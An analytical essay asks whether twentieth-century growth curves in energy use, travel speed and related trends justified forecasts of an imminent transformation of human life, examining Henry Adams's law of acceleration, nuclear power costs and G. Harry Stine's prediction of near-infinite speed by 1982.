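# Did Twentieth-Century Exponential Trends Justify Expecting an Imminent Transformation of the Human Condition?

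## How a growth curve becomes a forecast

Throughout the twentieth century, scientists, engineers and historians measured the growth of energy use, travel speeds, population, scientific publishing and computing power. Many of them saw the curves steepen and concluded that human life would change beyond recognition within a few decades. They extrapolated, assuming that past trends would keep their form. It is hard to say in general whether this was good reasoning. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, held for decades after people began to rely on it, but other trends stopped following their earlier curves within a few years.

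In the 1950s the United Nations projected world electricity demand fairly accurately for 1975 but far too high for 2000 (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). It expected demand to reach 5,000 terawatt-hours by 1975, which meant growth of more than 7% a year, or a doubling every decade. That was only 7% too low, so anyone who checked the forecast in 1975 would have had good reason to trust it. But the projection for 2000, 19,000 terawatt-hours, was almost 49% too high. The UN had allowed for growth to slow to about 5.5% a year after 1975, but actual growth was almost two percentage points lower than that.

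A *transformation of the human condition* is a change in what nearly all human lives have had in common: people age and die, they live with scarcity, most of them have to work, and no other minds on Earth are more capable than theirs. Antibiotics, air travel and the telephone changed many lives but do not meet this definition, since people who have all three still grow old and go to work. *Imminent* means expected within a few decades of the forecast, soon enough that many of its first readers could hope to see the result.

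### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. If N is the quantity and t is time, the equation is

dN/dt = aN

where a is a constant. The amount added each year is proportional to the amount already there, so the doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) never changes. At 7% a year it is about ten years, and at 3.6% it is about twenty.

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the page multiply the quantity by equal factors. This made forecasting look easy. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range energy forecasts for the United States, describes drawing straight lines on graph paper as the oldest method of projecting a trend, and notes that American energy use stayed close to such a line for considerable periods. *Trying to fit exponential data*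 points out that taking logarithms also simplifies the statistics, because it turns the problem into fitting a straight line, which statisticians understand very well. But small errors that matter over decades are hard to see on this scale. Two lines that differ by one percentage point of growth a year look nearly parallel, yet after thirty years the quantities they project differ by about a third.

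In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the quantity:

dN/dt = aN²

Doubling N now doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. On a logarithmic scale, the line bends upward and becomes vertical at year 80. The forecasts of infinite speed by 1982 and an infinite human population in 2026 are based on curves that reach infinity at a finite date.

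*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the general case, dN/dt = aNʳ, in which r = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth and any r above 1, not just r = 2, makes N reach infinity at a finite date. If r is really 1.0, a forecaster who estimates it at 1.1 makes a small error in fitting the data but will wrongly predict that N reaches infinity on a particular date.

Using such a model doesn't require believing that the quantity will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models does. He takes the date as a limit before which the model must break down, because something the equation leaves out will take over. Mathematics gives a reason to expect this. If each cycle of a feedback loop takes some minimum time, as in human reproduction, only finitely many cycles fit in before any given date, so the quantity cannot reach infinity however much each cycle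 adds. It can still grow faster than any exponential. Under the equation dN/dt = N log N, for instance, the logarithm of N itself grows exponentially. This double exponential growth curves upward forever on a logarithmic scale but never becomes vertical.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K)

While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly the exponential one. A quantity that has reached 1% of its ceiling has lost only 1% of its original growth rate. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where N is half of K, and then flattens out, forming an S. On a logarithmic scale, it starts as a straight line and gradually levels off.

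Forecasters sometimes extend an exponential trend without considering an obvious limit. In the 1960s, the energy analyst Chauncey Starr plotted the share of American energy used to generate electricity on a logarithmic scale and found a straight line, rising 2.6% a year. A share cannot exceed 100%, but Craig and colleagues observe that Starr did not consider in his article where the limit might come. The trend implied a share of 50% by 2000, but the actual share was 33%.

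### Why early data cannot settle the matter

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000. The table compares its growth with an exponential that starts at the same rate and with a third curve that has a ceiling of 10,000.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 487 |
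| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After three doubling times, the exponential and the lower logistic curve differ by less than 1%, and after six, by 6%. Historical figures for energy or population can easily be wrong by that much. Even with perfect figures, a forecaster who drew an exponential through the starting value and the value after six doubling times would overestimate the doubling time by only 1.5%, and the data would appear to fit a straight line very well on a logarithmic scale. After nine doubling times, the logistic curve is a third below the exponential. After twelve, the exponential is five times as high as the logistic curve.

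Even after sixty-fold growth, nobody could tell from the record whether the ceiling lay at 1,000 or 10,000, or whether there was one at all. The difference greatly affects the forecast date, because a ceiling ten times higher delays the slowdown by 3.3 doubling times, or 33 years for something that doubles every decade.

Fitting an exponential assumes that growth has no ceiling, but fitting an S-curve and estimating the ceiling from the data does not help much. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) calls this "hopeless" when the data cover only the early part of the curve. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, so its ceiling is often too low. The survey therefore recommends that a forecaster with several fits to choose from favour the one with the highest ceiling.

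The problem persists with modern data, where the same points can support opposite forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long human experts need for it. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was in June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. That gap overstates the S-curve's advantage, because the S-curve has an extra parameter and because METR fitted its line to the logarithms, whereas this measure of error gives the most weight to the latest and largest values. Ge and colleagues offered the fit to show how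 fragile such forecasts are, and said explicitly that it was not a forecast of their own.

Ge and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that is relevant to much older forecasts. Many long trends are made up of successive technologies, each with its own S-curve, and an envelope curve drawn over all of them can keep rising while each one levels off. The paper models overall capability as the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. This product grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as one component after another levels off, and flattens once the last has passed its inflection point. The envelope therefore keeps rising as long as new technologies keep arriving. Unbroken past growth shows that they did arrive, which is some evidence that they will again, but the curve contains no information about what the next one would be.

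Better evidence has to come from knowing what drives the growth. In *Technological Forecasting*, steven0461 and weverka write that anyone who extrapolates an exponential has to consider all the mechanisms that might curtail it. Craig and colleagues describe a case in which forecasters did so. Household air conditioning spread through California's Sacramento valley from the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every home there had it. The California Energy Commission reasoned that a home with air conditioning does not need it installed twice, and partly on that basis, it correctly concluded that growth in electricity demand would slow. The argument could have failed if people had built much larger houses or kept them much colder, but the commission had a reason to expect slower growth, which it could not have found by fitting a line to past demand. The US Energy Information Administration's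 *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* shows that growth in electricity demand also slowed nationally, falling in every decade after the 1950s, from 9.8% a year between 1949 and 1959 to 0.7% in the first decade of the 2000s.

### From a trend to changed lives

Even a trend that continues exactly as drawn does not amount to a transformation. A forecast that reasons from a curve to a new human condition needs three things to be true:

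1. The trend continues.
2. The trend brings the capability that the forecaster expects from it.
3. The capability changes human life in the way described.

A prediction that computers will soon free everyone from work, for example, holds only if chips keep improving, better chips lead to machines that can do people's jobs, and societies then let people stop working rather than find them something else to do.

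A forecast that depends on every step in this chain can be much less likely than any single step. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that the trend will continue, gives the capability a 50% chance if it does, and gives the change in human life a 50% chance if the capability arrives. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%, though none of the individual estimates seems pessimistic. For an even chance overall, the forecaster would need to be nearly 80% confident at every step.

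The growth curve is evidence about only the first step. In this example, certainty that the trend would continue would raise the total from 0.2 to 0.25. Forecasters who focus on collecting more data points and drawing a better line are working on what may already be the strongest part of the argument. The other two steps need different evidence, about what the capability requires and how people respond to it.

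One can object, with some justification, that any forecast looks unlikely if a critic splits it into enough parts. steven0461 and weverka warn against elaborate predictions that fail if any one detail is wrong, but they also describe models that avoid this problem by counting the several ways an outcome could happen. A capability might arrive by another route after the original trend has stalled. So the figure of 0.2 is the chance that the forecast comes true for the reasons given, and the chance that it comes true by any route is at least that high.

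### True forecasts and justified ones

A forecast can come true without support from the evidence available at the time, or fail despite having it. American energy forecasting, which Craig and colleagues examined once the outcome for 2000 was known, has a clear case of each.

The last official US energy forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, but it was too high by nearly a factor of two. It projected that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000, assuming growth of 3.6% a year. Energy use had grown at about that rate for two decades, and it had risen in step with the economy for even longer. The embargo then drew attention to efficiency, energy use stopped rising in step with the economy, and the country used 103 exajoules in 2000.

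That defence applies to their central estimate but not to their confidence. Craig and colleagues found that forecasters of the period systematically understated their uncertainty, and that actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. The embargo cannot excuse all of these forecasts, since one from 1979, well after the shock, assumed energy prices for 2000 that proved roughly right and still overestimated consumption by more than 60%. Its makers did not foresee how far technology would change the amount of energy people needed.

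*Resources in America's Future*, a study published by Resources for the Future in 1963, forecast American energy use in 1980 about correctly, but by luck. Use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and much more slowly after the 1973 oil embargo, which the study did not predict, and the two errors happened to cancel by 1980. The accurate figure for 1980 was therefore poor evidence that the method was sound. By 2000 the errors no longer cancelled, and the study's middle projection of 141 exajoules was more than a third too high.

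In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted disaster from population growth, that five metals would be cheaper in real terms ten years later. Simon won, and many people took this as proof that technology overcomes scarcity. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of the time. Because the 98 periods overlap heavily, they contain only about ten separate decades' worth of evidence. That is too little to show that Ehrlich had the better theory, but enough to show that Simon's single win was weak evidence for his own.

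## Energy: Henry Adams's law of acceleration

Henry Adams, an American historian and a grandson of President John Quincy Adams, was among the first to predict a new human condition from a growth curve. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he used coal to measure the progress of society. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and that engines in 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton as those of 1840. Six doublings multiply a quantity by 64, so on his figures the tonnage grew only 16 to 21 times, and better engines accounted for the rest.

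Adams illustrated the rule with the ocean steamer. In 1905 anyone could pay a small sum to cross the ocean on a ship with engines of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which Adams thought accurate enough for his purposes. But he did not compare this result with the engine of any real ship, so it isn't evidence for his rule. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 50 years, or perhaps 25, and he carried the same rate back to 1400 "to save trouble", leaving statisticians to correct it.

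Adams concluded that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American living in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would be "a sort of God" compared with anyone earlier. He expected the change to start well before 2000, because one more generation of acceleration would require a new kind of mind. He wrote that the human mind had always coped and that nothing yet proved it would fail, "but it would need to jump".

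Doubling every ten years multiplies power by 1,024 in a century, which is still a limited amount. Adams took the idea of an inexhaustible supply from physics, after the discovery of radium convinced him that every atom held energy. He was right about the atoms, and this was a better reason for optimism than the coal curve, but it did not show what extracting the energy would cost.

Adams knew that John Stuart Mill and two generations after him had expected growth to give way to a stationary period, and he could fairly point out that they had been wrong for fifty years. He also allowed for a ceiling, writing that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it "must reach its limits of growth". His data could not rule this out because they covered only six doublings, too few to tell an exponential from an S-curve with a high ceiling, and his forecast for 2000 needed ten more.

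### The end of thought in 1921

In an essay that he finished on the first day of 1909, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", Adams put dates on the jump. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had worked out the mathematics of how substances change between phases such as ice, water and steam. Adams supposed that human thought also passes suddenly from one phase to another, and he calculated how long each phase would last:

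1. The mechanical phase began around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and ended in 1900, after 300 years.
2. In each phase, thought moves at the square of its speed in the phase before. If its speed in the religious phase was 36, its speed in the mechanical phase was 1,296.
3. Durations follow the rule in reverse, so each phase lasts the square root of the one before. Working backwards, the religious phase comes to 300², or 90,000 years.
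4. The electric phase lasts √300 years, which Adams rounded to 17.5, and ends in 1917.
5. The ethereal phase, which takes its name from the ether that physicists then thought carried light, lasts √17.5, or about four years. Thought reaches "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Adams also tried a mechanical phase of 400 years, ending in 2000. The electric phase then lasts 20 years and the ethereal phase about four and a half, which puts the end at about 2025. He considered the difference negligible.

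The arithmetic has no physical meaning, because the square root of a duration depends on the unit. The root of 300 years is about 17 years. But 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. Over both phases, the choice of unit moves the end of thought by three centuries:

| Unit | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |
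| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |

If Adams's calculation is done in months instead of years, thought would have reached its limit before he finished the essay. The later date, 2025, is no more reliable, since the same calculation in decades gives 2088. This is a reason not to connect 2025 with recent progress in artificial intelligence.

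The formula also never reaches an end, whatever unit of time is used. Repeated square roots of 300 are 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on, approaching 1 without ever falling below it. Measured in years, Adams's phases would therefore go on forever, with the later ones each lasting a little over a year, whereas hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Adams got an end date only because he stopped after the ethereal phase.

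Adams did not derive any of this from the coal data. In the same essay he put the growth of power in the nineteenth century at ten doublings, which is ordinary exponential growth and implies no final date. He took the squares from an analogy with gravity and electricity, and in 1904 he had remarked of them that "any other formula would do as well". He was also unsure what would happen at the end, which makes his forecast very hard to prove wrong. He allowed that thought might settle into the long stationary period that Mill had foreseen, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change of water to vapour.

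The evidence is mixed on how seriously Henry Adams meant his law. His brother Brooks wrote that Henry dearly loved paradox and liked to startle his guests, but was intensely serious about his philosophy in his last years. Brooks was hardly a neutral witness, since he agreed with the essay's conclusions. Henry himself wrote that nature rarely acts "rigorously on the square", and that if his arrangement did not fit the facts, the physicist should assign new values and try again. Eric Hatch, a literary scholar, concludes in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that the theory fails as science and that the dynamo, Adams's symbol for the electric age, works better as metaphor.

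But Adams expected a break before he devised the formula. Hatch quotes a letter of November 1900 in which Adams told his friend John Hay that whoever got to 1930 would wish he hadn't, and that the new period would break its neck if it tried to keep up the speed. Adams probably believed in earnest that a rupture would come within a generation or so, but was much less committed to the dates 1917 and 1921.

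### Energy use after Adams

World energy use kept growing, but far more slowly than Adams's rule required. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), it passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025 and has risen sixfold in 75 years. That is 2.4% a year, or a doubling every 29 years. Doubling every decade would have multiplied energy use by about 180. Adams counted useful power, so the comparison should allow for better engines, but even with a threefold gain in efficiency, useful power would have grown only 18-fold.

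World population more than tripled over the same 75 years, so energy use per head rose by only about 80%. It is now roughly 73 gigajoules a year, or 69 million British thermal units (Btu), about a quarter of the American figure.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a long series of US energy data, measured in quads. A quad is a quadrillion Btu, slightly more than an exajoule.

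| Year | Total use (quads) | Use per head (million Btu) | Use per dollar of GDP (thousand Btu, 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33.5 | 220 | 13.6 |
| 1960 | 43.9 | 243 | 12.6 |
| 1970 | 66.0 | 322 | 12.4 |
| 1980 | 76.0 | 335 | 10.5 |
| 1990 | 82.3 | 330 | 8.2 |
| 2000 | 96.7 | 343 | 6.9 |
| 2010 | 95.1 | 308 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 88.9 | 268 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 95.5 | 282 | 4.0 |

Energy use per person peaked in 1978–79, according to BloombergQuint's *Hey, Energy, We're Kind Of Over You*. It came close to that level again around 2000 and has mostly fallen since. Total use kept rising for longer because the population was growing, and reached its record of 99 quads in 2007.

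Some people extrapolated the flat stretch too. Richard Duncan, who cited Adams, predicted in *The Olduvai Theory* that world energy production per head would fall steeply from about 2008 and world population would drop to two billion by about 2050. The steep fall in energy production did not happen. The American Geosciences Institute put average use at 75 million Btu per head in 2015, and total supply has since reached a record high.

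### Too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also looked forward to the end of famine and to much longer lives. By the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000. The engineer G. Harry Stine went further, forecasting that one person would command the energy of the sun by 1981.

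The number of American reactors in operation peaked at 112 and was 94 in 2025, according to the EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). Worldwide, nuclear power supplied 8.8% of electricity that year. The EIA's price series shows that American households paid 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 1960, 5.7 cents in 1970 and 5.4 cents in 2025, in constant 1982–84 dollars. The price fell by about a third in the 1960s, when nuclear power was barely getting started, and has changed little on balance since.

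One weakness of Strauss's forecast was that nuclear fuel, though very cheap, is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Almost all of the cost lies in building the reactor, as the economist Robin Hanson notes in *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Households also have to pay for the wires that deliver the electricity. So the abundance of energy in the atom, which had impressed Adams, mattered less than the cost of construction.

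For a while the cost of nuclear power seemed to be falling. In *Nuclear power learning rates* (2016), Peter Lang estimated the learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. Until about 1970 it was 23% in the United States and between 27% and 35% in the other countries he studied, apart from India. After that, costs rose as capacity grew in every country he studied except South Korea. Each doubling of capacity raised costs by 94% in the United States and by 82% in Germany.

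### Why growth stopped

Price is the obvious possible cause. American spending on energy rose from 7.7% of GDP in 1970 to 13.3% in 1981, and people responded by using less. In *Use of energy explained*, the EIA attributes lower energy use to efficiency standards for appliances and cars, stricter building codes, a decline in the manufacture of metals and other energy-intensive materials, and migration to warmer states. The effect was large in driving, where annual mileage per vehicle rose by 11% between 1970 and 2024 while fuel use per vehicle fell by 30%.

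But expensive energy cannot be the whole explanation, because energy use did not return to its earlier growth rate when prices fell again. Between 1960 and 1970, the real price of household electricity fell by 35% and total energy use per head rose by 33%. Between 1985 and 2000, the price fell by 30% and petrol also got cheaper, but energy use per head rose by only 10%. The comparison is crude, because many other things changed between the two periods, but it suggests that demand had become less responsive to price.

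Saturation would explain that. A family with a warm house and a car for each driver does not need a second set, just as Californians did not need a second air conditioner. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Per Capita Transportation Sector Energy Consumption Has Been Relatively Flat Since 1974* (2020) reports that transport used 54% more energy per head in 2019 than in 1950, but no more than in 1974, and that industrial use per head fell by 36% from its 1973 peak. Part of the industrial decline occurred because energy use moved abroad, to the countries that now make the goods.

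Saturation holds only for the products that people already have, and a new product that needed a lot of energy could start growth again. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has worked mainly on nanotechnology, thinks that such products were on their way and that regulation stopped them. In *Running on Empty* (2021), a chapter of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he writes that usable energy grew about 7% a year over three centuries, a trend he calls the "Henry Adams Curve". He attributes 3 percentage points of that growth to population, 2 to efficiency and 2 to energy use per person.

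According to Hall, nuclear power should have continued the curve after coal and oil. Its costs were falling by about 25% per doubling of capacity in the 1950s and 1960s, until a culture that had turned against energy overregulated it. He argues that the lack of abundant energy prevented flying cars and slowed progress in almost everything except computing. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars* argues that computing was the one technological revolution of the past 50 years because it was the only one that needed no more power than 1970s technology could supply.

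There is good evidence that regulation made American reactors more expensive. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare environmental impact statements, and the commission suspended licensing for 18 months. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the ruling affected 88 reactors being planned or built. He also cites a finding by Eash-Gates and colleagues that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and regulatory reviews, caused 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulators were partly responsible because they demanded design changes during construction.

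Hall's timing is less convincing. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises him as arguing that costs began to rise sharply when Jimmy Carter created the Department of Energy in 1977, but Lang dates the change to around 1970. Lang also found it in several countries, which rules out a purely American cause. The reviewer, who was sympathetic to nuclear power, thought the political analysis was the weakest part of the book.

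It is also uncertain how cheap nuclear power would have become. Lang (2017) calculated that if the early learning rates had continued, it could now cost about a tenth of what it does. This estimate is itself an extrapolation of a short pre-1970 trend over more than four decades. The data behind that trend are limited because manufacturers sold some of the first large plants at fixed prices and did not disclose the true costs.

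Even if regulation did ruin nuclear power, it may not have flattened energy use. Some people credit efficiency instead. Hall replies that efficiency was always part of the curve and improved at much the same pace before and after energy use flattened. The EIA's figures do not support him. American energy use per dollar of GDP fell by 0.5% a year between 1950 and 1970, and by 2% a year from 1970 to 2025. This measure also captures the shift from factories to services, but its decline does not look steady.

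The 7% curve had already failed before the 1970s. Total American energy use grew by 3.4% a year between 1950 and 1970, or about 4% with the gain in efficiency added. Energy use per head had been growing by about 2% a year, and that growth ended in the 1970s. Hanson writes that Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy per person if the earlier trend had continued. Fifty years of growth at 7% gives that factor of 30, but the 2% that Hall assigns to use per head gives a factor of only 2.7.

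One of Hanson's readers objected that the smooth curve was an illusion, because energy use per head had levelled off twice, with coal between the world wars and later with oil. On that reading, the Henry Adams curve is an envelope over successive S-curves, and it went flat because the next technology was late. Regulation may explain part of the delay, as may construction costs, which early forecasts badly underestimated. But efficiency, saturation and the decline of heavy industry are simpler causes of flat demand, and they would have slowed growth even if reactors had been cheaper.

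### Electricity and data centres

World demand for electricity rose by 3% in 2025, while demand for all energy rose by 1.7%. The Energy Institute names electric cars, data centres and AI among the new sources of electricity demand. At 3% a year, electricity demand would double in about 23 years. The EIA expects American electricity demand to grow faster through the end of 2027 than at any time since 2000, mostly because of data centres.

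Electricity use can grow without much growth in total energy use. Burning fossil fuels loses roughly two-thirds of their energy as heat, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. Total American energy use rose by about 1% in 2025 and was 0.7% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of milder weather. The quarterly forecasts for 2027 in the EIA's June outlook, covered in Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Energy Demand Dropping in 2026, Rising in 2027* (2026), add up to about 97 quads, still below the 2007 record.

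## Speed: the Air Force curve of 1953 and its extrapolation to 1982

G. Harry Stine's essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" (1961) was mainly about speed, and his forecast that one person would command the energy of the sun by 1981 was a side remark. The editor Judith Merril reprinted a shortened version as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. In the essay, Stine predicted that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982. He took the idea from a chart that, he wrote, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research had drawn up in 1953.

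The chart plotted vehicle speed against date. The table below uses the points Stine lists up to Mach 2 and adds the first crewed orbit, the current record and the doubling times. It takes Mach 1, the speed of sound, as 700 mph.

| Date | Means of travel | Top speed (mph) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | Running | 10 | – |
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 | 18,000 years |
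| 1800 | Ship | 40 | 9,000 years |
| 1905 | Train | 128 | 63 years |
| 1920s | Aeroplane | 200 | 31 years |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 | 10 years |
| 1947 | Aeroplane, Mach 1 | 700 | 19 years |
| 1952 | Aeroplane, Mach 2 | 1,400 | 5 years |
| 1961 | Spacecraft in orbit | 17,500 | 2.5 years |
| 1969 | Spacecraft returning from the Moon | 24,816 | 16 years |

Stine noticed that each means of transport got faster quickly and then levelled off at its practical limit. He thought the aeroplane's speed was already levelling off at Mach 2. But whenever one means of transport levelled off, a device built on a new principle took over, so the envelope curve over all of them kept rising and grew steeper.

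### Did the chart predict Sputnik?

According to Stine, Air Force officers used the chart in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth for good, soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959.

If the officers made this forecast, it was remarkably good, but the evidence for it dates from after the event. Stine wrote more than three years after Sputnik, and he cites no document and names no officer. His source was probably Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the office, with whom he worked closely in New York. Davis was in a position to know, so the chart is probably real. The date of late 1957 is harder to trust, because the US government announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite in 1957 or 1958, and anyone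 who redrew or recalled the chart after that could have known roughly when to expect one.

The officers also had a motive to draw a steep curve. Stine says they wanted to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should get moving. *An Air Force History*, an account of the service's space work up to 1959, blames conservative policy makers for obstacles to space projects before Sputnik.

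A forecaster in 1953 did not need the curve. Germany's V-2 rocket had reached about 3,500 mph during the war, and in 1946 American engineers had calculated how a rocket could put a satellite into orbit at 17,000 mph. The Air Force also had an older forecasting method, which was to ask experts. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a report that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the Army Air Forces in 1945.

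### The argument for 1982

Stine began by arguing that three groups had underestimated the pace of progress: most laypeople, who expected it to level off; scientists, who expected it to continue in a straight line; and science fiction writers, who expected it to grow exponentially. Recent events supported him. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. Early in 1958 *Look* magazine, pooling the opinions of scientists, put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. Even an exponential forecast would have been late, since speed doubled between 1947 and 1952 on Stine's dates, and at that rate people would have reached orbit in about 1970.

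But Merril's introduction to Stine's essay describes a second timetable, which *Look* published in January 1960. It correctly put men in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. *Look* had again combined the views of well-informed people, who by then presumably knew which rockets the two governments were building. So bold forecasts of the time could be correct without relying on a curve that went to infinity.

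With speed on a logarithmic scale, the curve still bent upward, so growth was faster than exponential. Stine then put time on a reversed logarithmic scale as well, which stretches out the recent years, and the curve still bent upward. He concluded from this shape that the curve would become vertical by 1982, and possibly sooner.

The first of these tests was sensible. *Retardation in Growth*, a chapter from an economic study of the 1930s, had recommended it for industries, and reported that several apparent cases of accelerating growth were, on proper analysis, cases of slowing growth. Stine's speeds pass the test, because the doubling time falls from thousands of years to a few. The test with reversed time is much weaker, because the result depends on the date from which one counts backwards, and Stine doesn't give his. A hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 1982 bends upward if one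 counts back from 2000, and flattens if one counts back from 1970.

Stine does not show how he arrived at 1982 either, and the date depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time is assumed to shrink. It had fallen to about 2.5 years by 1961. If each later doubling had taken 90% as long as the one before, speed would have become infinite in about 1983. At 80% the date is 1971, and at 50% it is 1963. If the doubling time had stopped shrinking, speed would never have become infinite. A handful of rough speeds is not enough to distinguish between these cases.

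Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would achieve near-infinite speed, so he concluded that if the curve was right, "a true scientific breakthrough of major importance" had to come within twenty years, and probably within the next few. He was inferring a discovery from speeds that nobody had yet reached, whereas forecasters normally cite a discovery as grounds for expecting higher speeds.

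He believed that all trend curves were rising in the same way and would become vertical before 2000. He expected one person to control the Sun's output by 1981, which is about 20 trillion times the rate at which all of humanity used energy in 2025. He also forecast that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that early in the twenty-first century the Earth would not have enough room for everybody. He thought engineers might have built a computer by 1970 with as many circuits as the human brain, a number he put at four billion.

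The forecasts for energy, population and computers failed, and people born since 2000 still age. In *PREDICTION*, a post to a futurist mailing list, Sullivan (1996) went through the essay item by item and called the figure of four billion pure guesswork. He still recommended the essay, especially to people who like to put dates on their predictions.

### Speed records since 1961

The record for human speed has stood since 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 mph on their way back from the Moon, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans*. That is only 42% above orbital speed.

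Artemis II, which in April 2026 took the first crew around the Moon since 1972, came close. NASA officials gave its top speed as 24,664 mph, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*. The pilot, Victor Glover, said the onboard displays had shown Mach 38.89, which NDTV converts to a higher figure of 29,839 mph. But as collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026) explains, a Mach number compares a vehicle's speed with the local speed of sound, which changes with the surrounding air. The article confirms that only the three astronauts of Apollo 10 have travelled faster, and it puts their record slightly lower, at 24,791 mph.

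NASA had expected about 25,000 mph. Felton, in *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?*, attributes the shortfall to a gentler re-entry, which NASA chose after the heat shield was damaged on the uncrewed Artemis I. Even a new record would have beaten the old one by only one or two percent. Spacecraft falling back from the Moon always arrive at about the same speed, because most of their acceleration comes from Earth's gravity. So the Artemis crew could travel farther from Earth than anyone before them without travelling faster.

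Uncrewed craft have gone much faster. The Parker Solar Probe, which gains its speed by falling towards the sun, reached about 430,000 mph in 2024. That is 17 times the Apollo 10 record and 0.06% of the speed of light.

For ordinary passengers, the curve flattened even earlier. Jet airliners cruised at 550 to 600 mph in the early 1960s, and they still do. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried passengers at about 1,350 mph from January 1976 until October 2003, but only 14 entered service and no supersonic airliner has replaced them. The United States also tried to build the National Aero-Space Plane, an aircraft that could fly to orbit. In 1989, seven years after Stine's date for near-infinite speed, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted an official saying that it still needed "a set of major breakthroughs". The government cancelled the project a few years later.

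### Why speed stopped rising

Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, 671 million mph. Einstein's theory implied this in 1905, and by 1961 physicists saw it confirmed every day in particle accelerators. Forecasters can seldom work out an upper limit from their data, but in this case physicists already knew one, about 15 doublings above orbital speed. Stine knew about it too, since elsewhere in the essay he asks whether thousand-year lives would make interstellar travel practical at speeds below that of light.

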